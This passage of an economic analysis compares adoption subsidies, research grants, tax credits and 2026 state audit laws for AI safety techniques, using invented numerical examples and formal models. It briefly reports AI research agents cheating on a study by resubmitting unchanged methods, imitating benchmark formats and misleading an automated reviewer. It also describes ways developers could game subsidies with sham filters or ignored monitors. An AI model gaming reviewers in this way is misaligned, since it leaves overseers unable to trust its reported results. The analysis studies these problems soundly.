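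Xu and colleagues point to evidence of such leakage in other markets. Collinson and Ganong (2018) found that a general increase in the value of housing vouchers raised rents but did little to improve homes or neighbourhoods. Ricker-Gilbert and colleagues (2011) found that subsidised fertiliser in Malawi partly displaced commercial purchases. This is more a failure of additionality than of pass-through.

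### A supplier that changes its terms

Xu and colleagues also built a formal model of a per-unit subsidy for AI use. The subsidy covers any use of an AI model, safe or not, so the results concern pass-through and do not compare safe techniques with cheap ones. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into a product for end users. In a second period, a rival offers another AI model at a low fee.

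The incumbent chooses a licence fee per unit of use, which can only be high or low, and a degree of openness. Openness covers the information, tools and rights that help the deployer adapt the model. In the first period, the deployer's profit is

profit = (θ − f + s) × Q − c × Q² / (1 + η)

In this model, a subsidy increases use if the licence fee and openness stay the same. The deployer maximises profit by choosing Q = (1 + η)(θ − f + s) / 2c, where Q is its effort on adaptation, which equals the amount of use. Here θ is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, f is the licence fee, s is the subsidy, η is openness and c scales the cost of effort.

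They may not stay the same, because both affect whether the deployer leaves in the second period. The deployer learns how to adapt the incumbent's model by using it, which divides the later cost of adapting it by 1 + kQ, where k measures the strength of learning. Openness helps the rival, since public tools and documentation divide the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η. At equal fees, the deployer stays with the incumbent if kQ is at least η.

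Depending on k, the incumbent does best with one of three strategies:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, disclose everything and let the deployer leave.
- Defend: charge the high fee but restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily, learns a lot and stays even with more openness.

A subsidy increases use under every strategy, but the extra use brings in more immediate revenue when the fee is high. For some values of k, the incumbent therefore changes strategy. A move from Defend to Harvest raises profits for the deployer and both developers and benefits end users, not counting the government's spending. A move from Dominate to Defend lowers the deployer's profits and harms end users. The incumbent becomes less open and raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the deployer pays more than it would without the subsidy.

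The size of this reversal follows from the model's formulas. With the numbers that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the subsidy (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 0.8 or 2.5, maximum openness of 1.5 and a subsidy of 0.5), and with k at 0.185, the results are:

| | Without subsidy (Dominate) | With subsidy (Defend) |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee, first period | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| Deployer's payment after subsidy, first period | 0.80 | 2.00 |
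| Openness, first period | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Use, first period | 3.43 | 2.08 |
| Use, second period | 8.59 | 8.13 |
| Incumbent's total profit | 9.62 | 11.70 |

The incumbent gains about 2.1, the deployer loses 3.0 and end users lose 7.5. The government also spends 5.1 on the subsidy.

With these numbers, the same formulas produce the reversal only if k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, a small part of its permitted range of 0 to about 0.26. The helpful switch from Defend to Harvest happens if k is between about 0.050 and 0.066. For all other permitted values of k, the incumbent keeps its strategy and the subsidy increases use, as a simpler analysis would predict.

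Part of the result also comes from allowing the incumbent only two fees. It can raise its fee only by 1.70, more than three times the subsidy, whereas a real developer could choose a smaller increase. The analysis also assumes that the rival's low fee is fixed and that there is only one deployer, which ignores the future value of what it learns and cannot use its experience with the rival's model. If experience carried over, the incumbent might give up the low-fee strategy with or without a subsidy, in which case the reversal would disappear.

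The model is still a useful warning about subsidies for safe techniques. A company that sells a safety filter could respond to a subsidy by raising its price and withholding the tools customers need to make the filter work well on their own tasks. An evaluator who tracked only the price would miss the withheld tools. Xu and colleagues suggest considering conditions on both the fee and the ease of adaptation, since a supplier bound by only one could adjust the other, but they do not test whether such conditions would work.

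### What counts as use

A funder that pays for use must first define a unit of use. Counting tasks works in an invented example, but in practice an AI agent's rewrite of a program could count as one task or five hundred small ones. Tokens are easier to count because developers already bill for them, but a payment per token rewards long answers. A payment per company or per model is the easiest to check, but it gives a developer no reason to extend the technique beyond its first task. The best unit is probably whatever drives the technique's cost. A filter's computing bill rises with the amount of text it reads, so tokens suit it fairly well, as long as the payment per token stays below what an extra token costs to produce.

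The funder also needs evidence that the technique ran and that it was the approved version. Logs and bills can show that some filter processed every answer. An auditor could then run a random sample of the logged answers through the approved version and check that the results match. This is harder when the developer updates its system every few weeks, because the approved version is soon out of date.

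A developer can collect the payment for a sham version of a technique in many ways. It can run a filter on everything but set the threshold so high that the filter never blocks anything. It can run a monitor and ignore the alerts, or apply an expensive technique only to tasks that were never dangerous. Redwood's point about companies that adopt safety measures to satisfy outsiders applies more strongly when the outsiders pay per unit.

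In the example, suppose that a sham version of the technique costs $0.02 a task, prevents no harm and passes the funder's checks. With a $0.10 subsidy, it earns a developer $0.08 on every task. The genuine technique gives the developer a net benefit of w − $0.20, so developers choose it only where their willingness to pay is at least $0.28. The funder now pays $10 million for 100 million supposedly safe tasks. Only 30 million of them are safe, and 25 million of those would have been safe without the subsidy. Each of the 5 million additional safe tasks therefore costs $2.00, ten times as much as under honest reporting.

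Audits can remove the temptation if the penalty is high enough. If an auditor detects the sham on a share q of tasks, and the developer must repay the subsidy plus a fine F for each one, then the sham stops being profitable when

q × ($0.10 + F) ≥ $0.08

If auditors catch 5% of sham tasks, the fine has to be at least $1.50 a task, or 15 times the subsidy.

A funder could instead pay for measured performance, for example by hiring outsiders to attack the system and scaling the payment to the share of attacks it stops. This would expose a filter that blocks nothing. But developers could tune their systems to the known attacks, and some tests measure the wrong thing. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a subsidy tied to those scores could reward developers for building more capable models.

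Good evidence is also expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which is 8% of the annual subsidy in the example. OpenAI supplied the credits free of charge, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A routine check of a filter should cost much less, but the auditor may depend on the developer for access in much the same way.

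### Proposals to reward safe adoption

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wants governments to reward AI companies for safety as well as threaten them with penalties. He calls this catalytic regulation and argues that it suits the United States, where there is little political support for new mandates. His proposals include a tax credit for safety research, priority in government purchasing and public honours for companies that lead on safety.

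The closest thing to an adoption subsidy is the "AI Safety Usage Credit" that Arbel describes, a tax reduction for businesses and individuals who subscribe to certified AI services. He gives 10% per token as an example. Because the credit goes to the buyer, it would also affect foreign developers who want American customers. Arbel compares it to tax advantages for energy-efficient products, which he says led Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers to redesign their products.

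A percentage credit, unlike a fixed payment, grows when the supplier raises its price. In the example, a 10% credit on the safe technique's $1.30 price is worth 13 cents, and taxpayers would bear a tenth of every price increase. If the choice of technique fully reflected the 13-cent saving, the safe technique's share would rise to 57.5%, at a cost of about $7.5 million a year, or 23 cents per additional task. The credit would also apply to every token from a certified service, including those for the birthday poems, so it is a poor fit for techniques that developers should reserve for dangerous tasks.

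Certification is the harder problem. Arbel wants it to cover properties that markets may not fully reward, such as resistance to hostile inputs and to deceptive alignment (the risk that a model only appears to share its developer's aims). He accepts that no complete set of criteria exists and would begin with common-sense requirements, which officials would update once or twice a year. If most leading systems already met those requirements, most of the credit would pay for use that would have happened anyway. Strict requirements would avoid that, but some of the properties he lists have no reliable test yet.

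Some of Arbel's supporting evidence has the same weakness. He cites a voluntary programme run by the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, in which participating sites have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. Safe workplaces are more likely to apply and to qualify, so the difference does not show how many injuries the programme prevented. Arbel describes his measures as low-cost but does not estimate what the usage credit would cost.

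### The audit laws of 2026

Any such credit would need independent auditors to check AI developers' claims. Three American states passed laws about such auditors in 2026, but none of these laws funds adoption. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bills, compares the auditors' role to that of the accounting firms that check company finances.

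Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether they have substantially complied with the law, assess their internal controls and identify material deviations. They must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

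These audits would meet only part of a subsidy programme's needs. An auditor who already examines a developer's controls could also check the logs behind a claim for payment. But the audits cover whether the developer has followed required processes, including its own published safety framework, and the law does not require anyone to count how often a particular technique ran. The fines are also small compared with the possible gains from a large subsidy. In the example, the sham technique would earn developers $5.6 million a year.

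CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. TechNet's objection would matter more for a subsidy, because a vague standard would then determine who gets public money.

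California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. The statute allows these organisations to charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A subsidy programme would need the same rule for its auditors, since a developer with millions of dollars at stake would be willing to pay more for a favourable finding.

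SB 813 does not require developers to undergo audits, but it gives them a small incentive to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The law defines an audit as a check on the controls that state law requires, so verifying a developer's claim to a federal tax credit would apparently fall outside that definition.

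A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits the law covers. They may not accept a job with a company while auditing it or have financial ties that would impair their independence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the state's costs for an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. A subsidy programme that relied on the register would avoid much of the cost of building its own.

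Virginia has so far only ordered a study. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license independent AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

Congress could still limit what states may require. Two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by the end of that month. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) describes the states as still acting without comprehensive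 federal legislation.

Even the original bill exempts state procurement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so a state could presumably still reward adoption by paying more for AI systems that use a safe technique when buying for its own offices.

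## How a research subsidy works

A research subsidy works by lowering the cost of the safe technique itself. Suppose, in the invented example, funded researchers cut that cost from $1.30 to $1.20 a task. The cost gap falls from $0.30 to $0.20, and developers use the safe technique on 50% of the 100 million yearly tasks instead of 25%, with no further payments. The $0.10 adoption subsidy led to the same use but cost $5 million every year.

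A funder can only pay for researchers and computing power, though, and can't guarantee that they will produce a 10-cent cost reduction.

### From funding to lower costs

Researchers may or may not find a usable result, and the result lowers costs only for developers who can apply it. In the example, as long as the gap stays between $0 and $0.40,

expected additional safe tasks a year = p × u × (c / $0.40) × 100 million

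where p is the chance that the research succeeds, c is the resulting cut in the cost gap, and u is the share of tasks on which developers can use the result. A project with a 40% chance of cutting the gap by 10 cents on 80% of tasks would add an expected 8 million safe tasks a year. The actual outcome would be either 20 million or none.

The value of p depends on how much research the money buys. That depends partly on wages, which a large subsidy may push up. The value of u depends on the technique. For example, Anthropic's linear probe reads numbers from inside the model, so a company that only rents a model through an API could not install one itself.

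Some of the delay comes before the research starts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, on 30 July 2025, according to AISI's *How to apply*. It awarded the first grants on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so nearly seven months passed before any grantee could start. In the example, each year of delay to a 10-cent saving means 25 million fewer safe tasks.

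More money also doesn't lower costs in proportion. Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its business customers has a formula for one kind of safety work, which is training on more safety data. A customer's cost per unit of output is

cost = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective number of safety examples, β describes how easily the model learns from them, b sets the size of the losses from imperfect safety training, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. If β is 0.5, the provider needs four times as much data to halve those losses and sixteen times as much to quarter them. These are the costs of accidents rather than the cost gap, but the same pattern probably holds for other kinds of spending on a method that researchers already understand. A new idea, such as the probes in Anthropic's filters, can lower costs much faster.

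### Why copying discourages research

Suppose ten developers of equal size share the 100 million tasks, and one of them could find the 10-cent saving for $1 million. Together the ten would gain $3.75 million a year. They would save $2.5 million on tasks where they already use the safe technique, and gain an average of 5 cents on each of the 25 million tasks that switch. If the other nine can copy the method at once, the inventor gains only $375,000 a year. If a better method then replaces it after two years, the inventor would earn $750,000 from a $1 million project, so it won't do the research, even though the industry would have gained $7.5 million and outsiders would have suffered less harm.

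If there are N equal developers and the others copy a new technique immediately, its inventor keeps 1/N of the industry's gain. A subsidy would have to cover 1 − 1/N of the research cost, or 90% with ten developers, for the inventor to take on every project whose gain to the industry exceeds its cost.

Arbel calls this the appropriability problem. He adds that when safety does win customers, a developer has a reason to keep its discoveries secret. One of his remedies is to let developers patent safety techniques but require them to license the patents to everyone at modest royalties. This would reward the inventor, but the royalty would also keep some developers from using the technique. In the example, a royalty of 5 cents a task would cancel half of the saving, and developers would use the safe technique on 37.5% of tasks, compared with 50% if a funder had paid for the same research and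 published it.

A developer can also lose the return on research to its own customers. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests in safety first and negotiates its fees afterwards. Because the money has already been spent, customers can bargain as if the research had been free. Suppose the research costs $4 million and is worth $6 million to the customers. With equal bargaining power and fixed fees, the developer recovers about $3 million, so it doesn't invest.

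These arguments apply to nearly all research on AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an "R&D wedge" that lowers the perceived return on every kind of research investment, because firms ignore the benefits to others. Spillovers alone would justify subsidising capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) too, so the case for favouring safety also depends on unpriced harm.

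### Broad and targeted research

A research subsidy can fund a whole field (broad research) or one technique (targeted research). Broad research is more likely to also make the cheap technique cheaper. If broad research cuts the cost of the safe technique by $0.10 and that of the cheap technique by $0.04, the gap falls by only $0.06, and safe use reaches 40%.

| Outcome | Safe technique | Cheap technique | Cost gap | Safe use |
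|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research, or targeted research fails | $1.30 | $1.00 | $0.30 | 25% |
| Broad research succeeds | $1.20 | $0.96 | $0.24 | 40% |
| Targeted research succeeds | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 | 50% |

This kind of leak can happen when the safe technique is an ordinary AI system with a filter added. If research cuts the safe technique's cost by 10 cents, 4 from the ordinary system and 6 from the filter, the ordinary system on its own also becomes 4 cents cheaper. Only the 6 cents saved on the filter narrow the cost gap between the two techniques and affect the developer's choice.

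A funder of targeted research may back the wrong technique. Suppose a targeted and a broad programme cost the same, and that success adds 25 million safe tasks a year for the targeted one and 15 million for the broad one. If the broad programme is certain to succeed, the targeted one does better on average only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the broad programme has an 80% chance of success, that threshold falls to 48%.

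The better choice depends largely on what the funder knows. Developers can measure the computing bill for filters on prompts and answers and see which parts of the system account for it, so a targeted grant has a good chance of success. But nobody knows which technique will work against deceptive behaviour in advanced systems, and there may not yet be one to target.

A funder can also divide its money among several targeted projects. If five independent projects each have a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. That is better than funding a single project with a 40% chance, if the five together cost no more and any one success would give the full saving. The 67% figure is too high if all five rely on the same mistaken idea.

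The leak has some benefit, because customers gain when ordinary AI gets cheaper. The number of tasks done with the cheap technique still falls, from 75 million to 60 million. Total use would have to grow by 25% to bring that number back to 75 million, which is unlikely after a price cut of 4%.

### Research that speeds up capabilities

One objection to safety research is that it may help developers build or release more dangerous systems sooner, which would be a more serious side effect than taking a few cents off the price of a task. InstructGPT shows how this could happen, because the training that aligned it also made language models much more useful as products.

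Safety research can also remove the faults that kept a product off the market. Nobody could sell a household robot that regularly injured people. If researchers fixed the common accidents but not a rare and much worse one, companies might start selling the robot and expose far more people to the remaining danger. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a survey on research priorities in AI reliability and security, similarly feared that advances in dual-use capabilities could offset the safety benefits of research into how new capabilities emerge as models grow.

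Faster progress would also leave less time for safety research. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, if AI systems replace one another twice as quickly, researchers can use the systems at each level of capability for only half as long.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, includes this leak in a formal model. A regulator arranges cooperation between AI developers, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. If F is the flow of funding, then

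growth in the rate of safety learning = α(1 − ρ)F

speed of capability growth = μ₀ + κρF

Here ρ is the share of the work that leaks into capabilities, α and κ describe how productive the money is in each use, and μ₀ is the speed of capability growth without the fund. Above a critical value of ρ, each additional deal speeds up capabilities more than it improves safety, and a larger fund does not solve the problem.

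Kapelko proposes measuring ρ by how closely the funded work correlates with the main factor behind models' scores on many benchmarks. This measure seems doubtful because safety scores tend to rise with general capability, which would produce a correlation even if safety research contributed nothing to capabilities. The model is more useful for its general point that the mix of projects can matter more than the size of the budget.

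Arbel responds to the objection by arguing that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. That may address fraud, but developers can relabel existing work without an elaborate scheme, and honest safety research can have unintended side effects.

A better reply is based on the relative size of the two fields. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. Suppose the ratio is 100 to 1 and 40% of new safety money leaks into capabilities research. Doubling the safety budget would then increase real safety research by 60% and capabilities research by only 0.4%. At a ratio of 10 to 1, capabilities research would grow by 4%. In a model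 described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, giving developers more resources can also improve safety when there are few firms.

This reply assumes that a dollar of leaked safety research speeds up capabilities no more than an ordinary dollar of capabilities research, and InstructGPT is a reason to doubt that. But a funder can favour work with little commercial use. For example, a cheaper filter against questions about weapons does not make the underlying model better at writing code. The objection is therefore stronger against some kinds of safety research than against research subsidies as a whole.

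### When a cheaper technique stays unused

A research project may narrow the cost gap without increasing adoption. Suppose the gap starts at $0.60 and research cuts it to $0.45. No developer in the example will pay more than $0.40, so adoption stays at zero. Another 15-cent cut would narrow the gap to $0.30 and raise adoption to 25%. A funder that judged the first project by adoption alone would call it a failure, even though the second cut would not have raised adoption without it.

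Even a small remaining cost gap can prevent adoption where willingness to pay is low. Arbel recalls that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and promoted them heavily, but gained no advantage over its competitors. Those buyers were declining protection for themselves and their families, and AI developers have even less reason to pay when the harm falls on strangers. Arbel's counterexample is Volvo, which made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let other manufacturers use the design, and built a successful brand on safety. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968.

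Research increases adoption most when, for many tasks, developers are willing to pay just under the current cost gap. It may do little where developers adopt safety measures mainly to satisfy critics who don't know about the technique.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is an example of broad research funding. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, it began with about £15 million, more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

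AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants work out at about £450,000 each on average. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and grantees can also get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers.

The projects come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Most of this work is a search for methods that will work on advanced systems, and their cost per task may not be known for years. But some of it addresses the safety tax directly. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, one of the Project's research agendas,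 covers how best to weigh a lower probability of harm against a less useful model.

One grant shows how easily broad research can also help the cheap technique. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict, and so perhaps easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use that change to train any model.

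OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services help fund the Project, although they might have spent some of that money on safety research anyway. Joint funding partly addresses the copying problem, since each company pays only part of the cost of results that all of them can use. But contributions are voluntary, so a company can still benefit from results that others paid for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a compulsory version, in which AI developers would have to buy insurance from a jointly run insurer that also funded shared safety research.

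In February 2026 the government said a second round of the Project would open that summer. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Gaps between rounds make it harder to build a research field, because people who train for this work need to expect that it will still be funded in a few years.

### Tax credits for safety research

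A government can also let developers choose the projects and pay part of the cost through the tax system. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 draft of a law review article, Eyal and Arbel proposed tax credits for basic and applied safety research, along with penalties for unsafe developers that would help pay for public research. The published version keeps the research credit and would take back tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe.

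Their model for the credit is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for research on rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the Act's credit changed what they spent it on. He sees the same problem with how OpenAI allocates its resources. It promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, he says, gave it only 1% to 2%. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the decades after the Act, but the Act also gave each of them seven years of market exclusivity, so the credit alone does not explain the approvals.

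The comparison also has a practical weakness, because regulators can approve a drug for a particular disease, but there is no agreed test of whether safety research has worked. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, reports that Eyal and Arbel would begin with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as interpretability research and testing against attacks, and refine them later. He adds that they worry tax officials may lack the expertise to tell genuine safety work from superficial work.

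*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a tax credit for 25% of qualifying spending in eight research areas, from alignment to data privacy. The credit would expire after ten years. Developers would have to spend more than in the previous year, maintain a public safety policy and publish their findings, with redactions for security. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group would urge Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

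The publication rule deals well with part of the copying problem because it turns private research into knowledge that everyone can use. The 25% rate is less convincing because it only reduces the cost of the $1 million project in the ten-developer example to $750,000, exactly what the inventor expects to earn. An equally expensive project worth $500,000 to the inventor and $5 million to the industry would still not go ahead. A grant covering the whole cost is better suited to research that others can easily copy, and a credit to research from which the developer keeps much of the benefit.

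Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* explains the proposal with a fictional developer that has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25% credit would give it $10 million. But the paper also describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the developer only $2.1 million at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, or about 5% of its research spending.

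Haykel says that the rule on the previous year's spending ensures the credit rewards new investment, but the example applies the 25% to the whole $40 million. A developer that spent $39 million the year before would receive $10 million for adding $1 million of research, while one that spent $40 million in both years would receive nothing. A credit on the increase alone would pay $250,000 for the extra $1 million. Developers with no profits would owe no tax for the credit to reduce, so Haykel suggests that it could be refundable or transferable for them.

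### Automated researchers

These proposals assume that safety research needs a lot of expensive human time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one high-end processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

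Each benchmark score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the new method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods improved safety on all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

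For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, taking an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one human proposal.

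This comparison favours the agents. They could test and revise their ideas, which the humans could not, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The $4 also excludes the cost of the processors that trained the models and of the human work of building the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They see people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

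The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, they imitated the format of the benchmarks or misled the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

In a smaller test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked for about 60 hours on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent used about 2,400 training examples to raise the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The test covered only the same ten problems, and Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes both models.

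If these results hold up, a research subsidy could fund far more work than before on problems that researchers can already measure. Developers would also need less subsidy to work on them. In the example, the inventor earns $750,000 from the 10-cent saving, so if the cost of the research fell from $1 million to $100,000, the inventor would fund it without a subsidy. Public money might then be better spent on the benchmarks and published research that the agents depend on. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried each version only once.

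The study did not measure the cost per task, and its results reveal little about dangers that have no benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

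## The two subsidies compared at equal spending

While it lasts, a 10-cent adoption subsidy leads to the same use of the safe technique as research that has cut the technique's cost by 10 cents. Which one gives a funder more for its money depends mainly on how much the research costs, how likely it is to succeed and how long it takes before developers can use the results.

### The break-even cost of research

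Over five years, the adoption subsidy in the invented example costs $25 million and adds 125 million safe tasks, or 20 cents per added task. This treats a dollar or a task in year five as equal to one today. Suppose a research project takes two years and then cuts the cost gap by 10 cents. It adds 25 million safe tasks in each of the remaining three years, or 75 million in total. At 20 cents each, those tasks would cost $15 million through the adoption subsidy, so the research is the better buy if it costs less than that.

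The general rule is

break-even cost = a × p × u × (c / $0.40) × 100 million × (T − d)

where a is what the funder pays per additional safe task under the adoption subsidy, T is the number of years that count and d is the delay before developers can use the result. As before, p is the chance of success, u is the share of tasks on which developers can use the result, and c is the cut in the cost gap. With a at 20 cents, each cent off the gap is worth $500,000 for every year of use, multiplied by p and u.

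| Research project | Expected additional safe tasks in five years | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certain success, gap falls by 10 cents | 75 million | $15 million |
| Even odds, gap falls by 10 cents | 37.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Certain success, but the cheap technique also gets 4 cents cheaper | 45 million | $9 million |
| Even odds, and the cheap technique also gets 4 cents cheaper | 22.5 million | $4.5 million |
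| Even odds, 10 cents, usable on 80% of tasks, three-year delay | 20 million | $4 million |

If the funder spends the full $25 million on research that is certain to succeed after a two-year delay, the research must cut the gap by almost 17 cents to match the subsidy within five years. If the chance of success is only 50%, no project can match the subsidy, because even removing the whole 30-cent gap would add an expected 112.5 million safe tasks, fewer than the 125 million that the subsidy buys.

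The comparison also depends on the size of the adoption programme, because larger subsidies cost more per additional task. A 1-cent subsidy costs 11 cents per additional task, so the research in the top row of the table breaks even with it at a cost of $8.25 million. A 30-cent subsidy costs 40 cents per additional task, which raises the break-even cost of the same research to $30 million.

A funder can also use research to shorten an adoption programme. Suppose it wants to keep the safe technique's share at 50% for five years. If an $8 million research project is certain to cut the gap by 10 cents after two years, the funder can pay the subsidy for those two years and then stop. It spends $18 million instead of $25 million and gets the same 125 million additional tasks. If the project has only a 50% chance of success, the funder expects to spend $25.5 million, because half the time it has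 to pay the subsidy for all five years.

### What the calculation leaves out

Research can keep saving money after year five, and each further year of use raises the break-even cost by $5 million if success is certain. A 10-cent saving that lasts ten years would justify spending $50 million. But AI developers often replace their systems, and a saving that lasts only one year would justify only $5 million. The adoption subsidy is more flexible because the funder can move the payments to a newer technique.

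Learning by doing can favour either subsidy. Suppose that every doubling of experience cuts the gap by 20%, as in the earlier example. A 10-cent subsidy that lasts one year then costs about 12 cents per additional safe task, counted over five years. If the funder pays it for all five years, the figure rises to about 25 cents, because the funder also pays for tasks the technique would have spread to anyway. Research that takes a further 10 cents off the gap after two years adds about 80 million safe tasks. It has to cost less than about $9 million to compete with the one-year subsidy, but it can cost up to about $20 million and still compete with the five-year one.

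The calculation also counts public money, which differs from the cost to society. Of the adoption subsidy's annual $5 million, $3.75 million is a transfer that leaves developers, suppliers or customers better off. The remaining $1.25 million is a real loss, which only the prevention of harm can justify. A research budget is entirely a real cost, because it pays for scientists and computing power that could have done other work. But successful research saves resources worth $3.75 million a year in the example, or $11.25 million over three years, so a project that costs less than this pays for itself even if the safe technique prevents no harm.

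Counting resources also makes research that helps the cheap technique look better. When the safe technique gets 10 cents cheaper and the cheap one 4 cents cheaper, there are fewer additional safe tasks, but the savings across all 100 million tasks come to about $5.95 million a year. A finance ministry might therefore prefer this project to one that helps only the safe technique, while a funder concerned only with safety would choose the opposite. (The ministry would also have to ask whether cheaper AI brings new harm.)

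Apparently nobody has compared the two subsidies directly for AI, either with data or in a formal model. Xu and colleagues model a payment for using AI but no research grant, and Kapelko models a fund for alignment research but no payment for use. Economists have compared adoption and research subsidies for electricity.

### A model of American electricity

*Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) compares six ways to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from power generation in the United States. Its model has two stages. In the first, which lasts five years, renewable power producers can invest in research and also gain experience by generating electricity. In the second, which lasts twenty years, their costs are lower as a result. Fossil and renewable producers sell the same product in a competitive market.

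The cost of renewable power depends on both kinds of knowledge:

cost = starting cost / [(Q / Q₁)^0.15 × (H / H₁)^0.15]

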